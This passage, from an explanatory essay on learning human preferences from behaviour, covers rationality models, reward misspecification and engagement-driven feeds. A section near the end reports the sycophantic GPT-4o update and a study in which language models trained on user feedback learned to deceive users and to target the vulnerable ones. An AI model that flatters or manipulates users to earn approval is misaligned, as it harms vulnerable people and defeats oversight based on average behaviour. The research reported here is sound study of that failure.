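P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where the sum runs over every available path ξ′, including ξ itself. The similarity s is 1 for two paths with the same features and falls towards 0 as their features grow apart:

s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

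Here d is the distance between the two lists of features, and σ sets how close they must be to count as similar. If the three paths on the right have identical features and the left path resembles none of them, the sum is 3 for each path on the right and 1 for the left. Together, the paths on the right then have the weight of one path, so the probability of going left returns to 0.50. If each pair of paths on the right has a similarity of 0.5, each sum on that side is 2 and the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.40.

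Bobu and colleagues tested the model in an online study. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. Another group saw one path on the left and three on the right. Based on the first group's choices, softmax predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did. This result differs from the softmax prediction by a statistically significant amount, but not from the LESS prediction, though the second group had only 37 people.

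Crowding also affects inference, because a learner using softmax infers too little from a demonstration that resembles many other good paths and too much from one that resembles few. With a real robot arm, the researchers had to estimate the denominator from a sample of paths, so they checked how much the inferred reward changed between samples. When the robot learned from a single demonstration, LESS gave steadier results in two of three tasks, at least with small samples. When the robot learned from 12 people's demonstrations together, softmax was steadier. The test couldn't show which model was more accurate, because nobody knew these people's true rewards.

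Unlike McFadden's nested model, LESS doesn't need anyone to sort options into groups, but someone still has to choose the features. A learner that recorded only a path's length and its distance from the obstacle could not distinguish left from right. It would treat all four paths as copies of one another and go back to predicting 0.25.

### How reliable the person is

In the original carpet room, a person who takes the tiles on 8 walks out of 10 satisfies β(w − 2) = log 4, so

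w = 2 + 1.39 / β.

From the same ten walks, the learner therefore infers a carpet penalty of 3.4 if it assumes β = 1, 2.7 if it assumes β = 2, and 4.8 if it assumes β = 0.5. A reliable person would seldom cross a carpet they cared about much, so the learner infers a smaller penalty when it assumes the person is more reliable. With any of these penalties, the robot would take the tiles in this room. But if the detour grew to 3 extra steps, a robot that assumed β = 1 would still take it, while one that assumed β = 2 would cross the carpet.

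*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* measured β instead of assuming a convenient value such as 1. The experimenters told people which reward function to pursue, collected their feedback, and found the β that made that feedback most probable. With simulated people, a learner that used the measured β did almost as well as one given the true value. When the simulated people were very unreliable, it did much better than a learner that assumed β = 1.

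Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. In the earlier example, a single mistaken choice lowers the odds on the true reward function by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, about 20 at β = 3 and about 22,000 at β = 10. Overconfidence was the main danger in these tests because they gave the learner only five pieces of feedback at a time. With so little feedback, a learner that assumes too low a β just stays uncertain for longer. With much more feedback, an underestimate can mislead it too. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 0.5, it will settle on a carpet penalty of 4.8 instead of 2.7, however many walks it watches.

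Measuring β improved what the learner inferred even from some simulated people who made systematic errors. It helped with people who cared too little about the future, but not with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The best-fitting β varied with the reward function for the optimistic people but stayed much the same for the short-sighted ones. A value measured on one task therefore still worked on the next for short-sighted people.

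The researchers also tried the method on seven real people, who found it hard to demonstrate a path with slippery controls but easy to compare two paths. Measuring β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference to those learned from comparisons. It helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request, since a robot that overrates demonstrations keeps requesting them. The method requires people to pursue an assigned goal, and it assumes that they pursue their own goals just as reliably.

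A person's reliability can also vary from one question to the next. Told about an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a way to give such answers less weight. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

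β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, but only about 1.7% of the time after training with a fixed β. A lower fixed β didn't help, because the biased labels still outnumbered the correct ones. Training with the adjusted β raised its accuracy to 67.6%.

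The result is impressive, but it depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Each question paired one correct answer with one biased answer, so spotting the bias was nearly enough to identify the correct answer. The score rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for four biases it recognised little better than chance. Many preferences have no correct answer, and the paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a language model discounts what people say they prefer.

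### Separating wants from mistakes

With a lower β, a program discards biased choices instead of learning from them. To learn from them, it needs a model of how the person turns wants into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that the program cannot infer this model from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

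They call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. The learner sees only the behaviour and looks for a planner and a reward function that would produce it together. If someone always takes the tiles, at least four explanations fit:

- They plan well and dislike crossing the carpet.
- They always pick the worst path and like crossing the carpet.
- They take the tiles regardless of what they want, and they want nothing.
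- They look only one step ahead, and each action they take is rewarding simply because it is the one they take.

Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But the last two explanations in the list consist of that description and a line or two of code, which makes them about as simple as an explanation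 can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward converts the first explanation into the second and takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish someone who dislikes carpets from someone who likes them and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the trivial ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would need many details like this. The formal results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character. They hold for languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a reward,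 in a few instructions.

The theorem is a strong objection to learning without assumptions, but modest assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. If the learner assumes that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random, it can reject the second and third explanations. If it also assumes that the reward can depend only on steps and carpet crossings, it can reject the fourth. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

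Giving people a known reward function can also help, because their behavior then shows how they plan, provided they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. According to Skalse and Abate, a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to use a separate step to learn how people plan ran into significant practical difficulties.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reached a decision. Suppose Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging by her cards, or she may want him to win and be judging by his confident manner. Someone who could see which information she used could tell these explanations apart, if they knew what each part of her reasoning stood for. Knowing this is much easier with labelled computer code than with a brain.

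### What a known bias can reveal

A person's bias can help the learner if the learner knows about it. Suppose the learner thinks the carpet penalty w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the person never makes random mistakes. A rational person takes the tiles whenever w is above 2. The learner already gives that a 90% chance, so watching one walk provides only 0.47 bits of information on average. Now suppose the learner knows that the two extra steps feel like ten to this person. The person then takes the tiles only when w is above 10, which is as likely as not, so one walk provides a full bit.

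The advantage disappears if the learner's model of the person leaves out the bias. A person with w = 8 will cross the carpet because the detour feels too long. A learner that models the person as rational will then infer that w is below 2.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects in simulations. In one, a driver merges onto a road. A driver who plans well merges and stays in the lane whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, so the mistake reveals the preference.

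The researchers also generated 20 small random problems and simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. For seven of the eight, when the learner observed enough behaviour, it could infer the reward better than from a rational person for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a model in which people weigh losses and gains unequally. But the learner was given the exact type and strength of the bias, and the researchers picked the most favourable strength afterwards.

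A learner that treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. A learner that knew the type of bias, but only roughly how strong it was, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging because psychologists can often identify a common bias without being able to say how strong it is in a given person.

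### How far a small error can spread

A model of human choice that is slightly wrong about very rare choices can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In the carpet room at β = 1, the inferred penalty w is 6.6 for a person who crosses the carpet on 1% of walks and 8.9 for one who crosses it on 0.1%. The penalties differ by 2.3, although the two people behave almost identically. Around a crossing rate of 20%, the same difference of 0.9 percentage points changes w by less than 0.1.

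In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that, in the worst case, a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the reward error.

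Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model of human choice are harmless. They considered a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward function fitting the behaviour exactly under its own, possibly wrong, model. They applied two tests to the inferred reward function. The easier one requires that the best behaviour under it is also the best under the true reward. The harder one requires that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

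| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Softmax over the long-run value of each action | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy, which corresponds to a wrong β |

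Suppose someone takes the tiles 50% of the time, crosses the carpet 30% of the time and stays at the door 20% of the time. They like the tiles best, but they would rather stay at the door than cross the carpet, and they cross it so often only out of habit. A learner using softmax will wrongly infer that they prefer crossing the carpet to staying. It will still correctly send a robot over the tiles, but if a sofa later blocks them, the robot will cross the carpet when the person would rather it stayed at the door.

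A wrong β is harmless in these theorems because the learner can compensate by rescaling the entire reward function. In the carpet room, the reward for each step was fixed at −1, which prevented this rescaling, so a wrong β changed the penalty. The order of the two original paths still stayed the same, and the error mattered only when the detour changed length.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a mistake about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount rate surprising, since researchers often choose that rate somewhat arbitrarily. But in their theorems, any change in the best behaviour, however slight, is a failure. They expect a nearly correct discount rate to lead to nearly correct behaviour, though the theorems don't establish that.

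### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone new to a film service may try several genres before deciding that they like thrillers best, so their early choices are weak evidence of their lasting tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), an observer sees such a person's choices but not how much they enjoyed them, and what it can infer about their tastes depends on how they learn.

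In the first case, the viewer gets steadily better at choosing, so their average shortfall from the best genre shrinks towards zero. An observer can then simply assume that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite genre. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the viewer's. But the observer may learn nothing else. A viewer who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or may enjoy all genres equally. The paper proves that no method can reliably recover the full reward function from such a viewer.

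A viewer who keeps choosing noisily reveals more about their preferences. In the second model, the viewer follows softmax with a fixed β, using estimates of each genre's value that approach the true values. The observer estimates the true values by taking the logarithm of each genre's share of the viewer's past choices. Suppose a viewer picks evenly among four genres for their first 40 films, then picks thrillers 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. At β = 1, thrillers are worth 1.95 more to them than any other genre. The first 40 choices affect the observer's estimate less as the viewer watches more films, so the implied difference rises, on average, from about 1.2 after 100 films to about 1.9 after 1,000.

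For this second kind of viewer, the paper proves a limit on the observer's total error. If the viewer learns quickly enough, the average error per film shrinks towards zero. Two related guarantees, about predicting the viewer's choice probabilities, are still conjectures. The proven limit applies only once the viewer has tried every genre at least once, and it is weak for genres they seldom choose. So a service that stops offering comedies after one disappointing evening will have little evidence of whether the viewer would have come to like them.

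## When people choose what they do not value

A guest at a party eats most of a bowl of potato chips. A host with a perfect model of how guests choose would correctly infer that the guest found each chip tempting in the moment. But the guest may not want a refill, and may even hope the host moves the bowl. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example to argue that online platforms mistake what people do for what they want.

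The host needs to know both what drives the guest's choices and what the guest wants on reflection. Better models of choice and more data help with the first, but a longer record of chip-eating may only make the host more confident about refilling the bowl. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show which choices were mistakes, so the host needs an assumption or other evidence to work out what the guest wants on reflection.

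### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. Each item appeals to an impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the person moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay in the feed.

While the reflective self is interested, an item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability q. Once that interest has gone, further items are worth nothing but still cost W, and the person leaves only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. On average, people see 1 / (1 − q) items that they want and p / (1 − p) that they don't, so

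session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p), and

value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The platform can observe the length of a session but not its value. With W set to 1, here are four possible feeds:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
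| Padded | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Making the feed more tempting and making it interesting for longer both lengthen the session from 5 items to 8. A platform that treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction will count the two changes as equally good, although one gives the user only a quarter of the value of the other. The padded feed does some harm even to a user who isn't impulsive, because they need longer to get what they came for, as when a series of long instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

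Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the most valuable one, it must be either more tempting or padded in this way. If no item is very tempting and all are worth about the same, maximising session length comes close to maximising value.

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. As the platform makes the original feed more tempting, sessions grow to 10 items at p = 5/6, where the value reaches zero. Beyond that point the person stops visiting, so the platform's data would show engagement rising steadily until one of its most active users suddenly quit.

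More tempting items can also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v = 2 + p and q is still 0.8. A session's value to the user then rises from 5 to a peak of 6.5 at about p = 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions average 14.5 items and are worth nothing to the user.

The platform in this model is trying to help its users, so its mistake doesn't depend on a desire to sell advertising. But the model is theoretical, with no data, and it simply assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. If someone enjoys an evening of silly videos and later says they should have read a book, the later judgment isn't obviously the right one.

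### An audit of Twitter's ranking

To find out whether people want what an engagement-based ranking gives them, researchers have to ask them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a baseline reflecting the person's own choices.

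Participants then rated both sets of tweets in a random order. The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking relative to the chronological baseline, in standard deviations. Participants answered the questions about partisanship and political groups only for tweets they considered political.

| Outcome | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
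| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All these effects were statistically significant. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking selected, so engagement was some guide to what they said they wanted. For political tweets, however, the ranking promoted angry ones, and people preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

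Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, though it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

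The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of them. A platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit recorded their reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in their views.

### Coins and clicks

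Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they did not engage significantly more with the high-quality sources.

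The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one, leaving only 20 participants. The method may also have widened the gap. People were meant to follow their instincts under time pressure in one task and an ideal in the other, so they had reason to answer differently even if their preferences were stable.

In interviews, the participants also built a feed for a fictional young person from 15 posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random feeds did. They were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit. Kim and colleagues used fictional people so that participants would feel less pressure to give respectable answers. But this meant participants were choosing for someone else, and people may be readier to recommend a balanced feed than to choose one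 for themselves.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because what people say may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. Platforms also have practical reasons to rely on choices. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain roughly 4% of the variation.

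Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry. On a five-point scale, few people choose anything below 4. A platform can even test wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers support a decision it already wants to make.

Ranking by engagement does bring people back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. Several platforms told the workshop that people with chronological feeds also returned less often, even after months or years. The usual rankings in these experiments also included measures of quality, so predicted engagement can't explain the whole difference.

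In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so a return is better evidence of value than a long session. But it shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. The person with the more tempting feed keeps coming back even though a visit is now worth 2, compared with 5 for the original feed.

### Behaviour that the system has shaped

A platform that ranks posts by inferred reward changes what people see next, and then learns from how they react. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study described liking a single conspiracy-theory post and then getting many similar ones. Later clicks in such a feed are choices from a set of options that the first click helped create.

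Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found signs of such a loop on X (formerly Twitter). They used a language model to label the basic values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the stated values of 715 American users. On average, users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with the values that X's ranking promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a second study.

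Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts they object to may be shown more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally. The evidence about replies is also thin, because only 6.8% of the 961 engagements they recorded from 149 people were replies.

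A ranking can also influence which accounts people follow and what authors write. The ranking in the Twitter audit had therefore partly shaped the chronological baseline it was compared with, so the audit may have understated the ranking's long-term effect.

People may also change their choices when they learn how a recommender uses them. Someone may skip a gossip video they would enjoy because they don't want gossip in tomorrow's feed. In reward-rational choice, each option then includes its effect on future recommendations as well as the video itself. A learner that treats the skip as a judgment of the video alone will underestimate how tempting it was, though its estimate may be closer to what the person wants on reflection.

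Some users try to influence other people's recommendations. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content or avoided it for this reason. The paper models a recommender that finds patterns of taste shared by many users and discards the weak ones.

Suppose 90 readers give a popular book a rating of 1 and the other 10 give a niche book a rating of 1, with every other rating at 0. The singular value, the usual measure of a pattern's strength, is √90 ≈ 9.5 for the first group and √10 ≈ 3.2 for the second. A recommender that discards patterns with singular values below 4 will learn nothing about the niche readers and offer them the popular book. If ten fans of the popular book also rate the niche book at 0.9, the weaker pattern's singular value rises to 4.1 and the recommender keeps it. Those fans still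 get the popular book, because they rated it higher.

Fedorova and colleagues prove conditions under which such a campaign improves some people's recommendations without making anyone's worse. In their simulation with Goodreads data, a campaign significantly improved recommendations for readers of the targeted niche books and had little effect on overall accuracy. Although the ratings were insincere, the recommender learned more about the minority's tastes from them than it would have from honest ones. People could also use the same mechanism to do harm, through bots or organised bad reviews.

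### When approval becomes the target

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written, an assistant can write whatever earns the best reaction. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

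*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's explanation was that it had trained too much on short-term feedback, specifically users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This new reward signal had weakened the influence of the company's other reward models. These ratings are explicit feedback, so replacing clicks with ratings doesn't by itself solve the problem. A thumbs-up usually shows how an answer seemed just after the person read it, before they acted on the advice.

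OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because A/B tests with users were positive. Those tests offered little protection because they also measured users' short-term reactions. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The diagnosis comes from OpenAI itself, and a single episode isn't enough to determine how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

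Williams and Carroll (2024) studied the danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled practical uses. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

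Some invented figures show why training can produce this pattern. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. An honest answer earns a thumbs-up from 70% of users, vulnerable or not, while a manipulative one earns it from 95% of vulnerable users but only 40% of the rest. The overall approval rate is then 70.0% for honesty towards everyone, 41.1% for manipulating everyone, and 70.5% for manipulating only the vulnerable users. Training that maximises approval therefore favours targeted manipulation, even though the gain is tiny. Someone who checked 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

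The experiment shows that good average behaviour is weak evidence of safety when a model can tell its users apart. Because the users were simulated, the results don't establish how many real people are vulnerable or how a deployed assistant would behave.

### Anchoring engagement to a trusted signal

One remedy is to interpret engagement data using a more trustworthy signal. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter's notifications. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and used the "See less often" button as the trustworthy signal, or anchor, assuming that nobody presses it for a tweet they value. They then estimated the probability that a user valued a tweet, given what the user did with it.

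In a simplified example, Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and assumes that people value half of them. If people press the button for 50, they must press it for one in ten of the 500 they don't value. If people reply to 200 notifications and press the button for 4 of those, the same rate means that about 40 of the 200 were unwanted. So when someone replies to a notification, there is an 80% chance that they valued it.

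The calculation goes wrong when people need to look at a tweet before they can reject it. Suppose they click 500 of the notifications and press the button for 40 of those. If they press it for one in ten unwanted tweets, 400 of the 500 were unwanted, and a click looks like a sign of dislike. But if people who have clicked press it for one in five unwanted tweets, only 200 were unwanted, and a clicked tweet has a 60% chance of being valued.

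Milli, Belli and Hardt found this problem in their real data. When their model ignored the relationship between clicking and pressing the button, it gave a clicked tweet a 32% chance of being valued. When they included the relationship, the figure rose to 65%. The full model gave 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link and 93% for replying.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how clicking affects use of the button, the researchers compared notifications chosen by an algorithm with others sent at random, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones. They describe this method as rough and advise care in using it.

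The figure for replies is especially doubtful. People who reply in anger may not press the button because they want to keep arguing, in which case the anchor does not record their dislike. Epstein and colleagues' results also suggest that replies are a poor guide to people's values, although their study looked at the main feed and used "values" in a broader sense.

The researchers checked that the estimates were plausible, for example that a retweet counted for more than a click. They didn't test whether people were better off with notifications chosen this way. They point out that engagement figures couldn't have shown this, and suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers and watching for complaints and users leaving.

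### Asking people, and asking them later

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers in their rankings. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to say the posts were worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

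A small survey can show whether engagement is a safe guide. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with the time they actually spend. In their model, someone with the more tempting feed wants 5 items and sees 8. The number of unwanted items is p / (1 − p), so 3 unwanted items imply that p is 0.75. Minimising unwanted time would be a poor goal in itself, though, because someone who never visits has no unwanted time.

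Platforms can also wait before judging what users value. Some ask about a session at the start of the next one, when users are no longer caught up in it. Others run longer experiments. When Facebook removed some measures of quality from its ranking, including one that detected clickbait, people saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above its original level within three months. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the ranking that led to less use later.

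Asking people about their lives as a whole comes closer to measuring what matters, but rankings rarely change the answers much. Effects on well-being or political polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. These experiments also miss effects that reach everyone at once, such as a change in what people write.

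User controls let people override what the system has inferred about them, but on most platforms at most a few percent of users use any control beyond the follow button. The few who do can still provide useful evidence. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model on signals such as closing a post and used the predictions in its ranking, users' survey ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Some people report or hide posts to harm an opponent, so platforms limit the influence of these signals.

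Even a setting that people deliberately control may not reveal what they want. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021 that compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35% left it on. The default evidently made a large difference, so neither figure is a reliable count of the people who wanted likes hidden.
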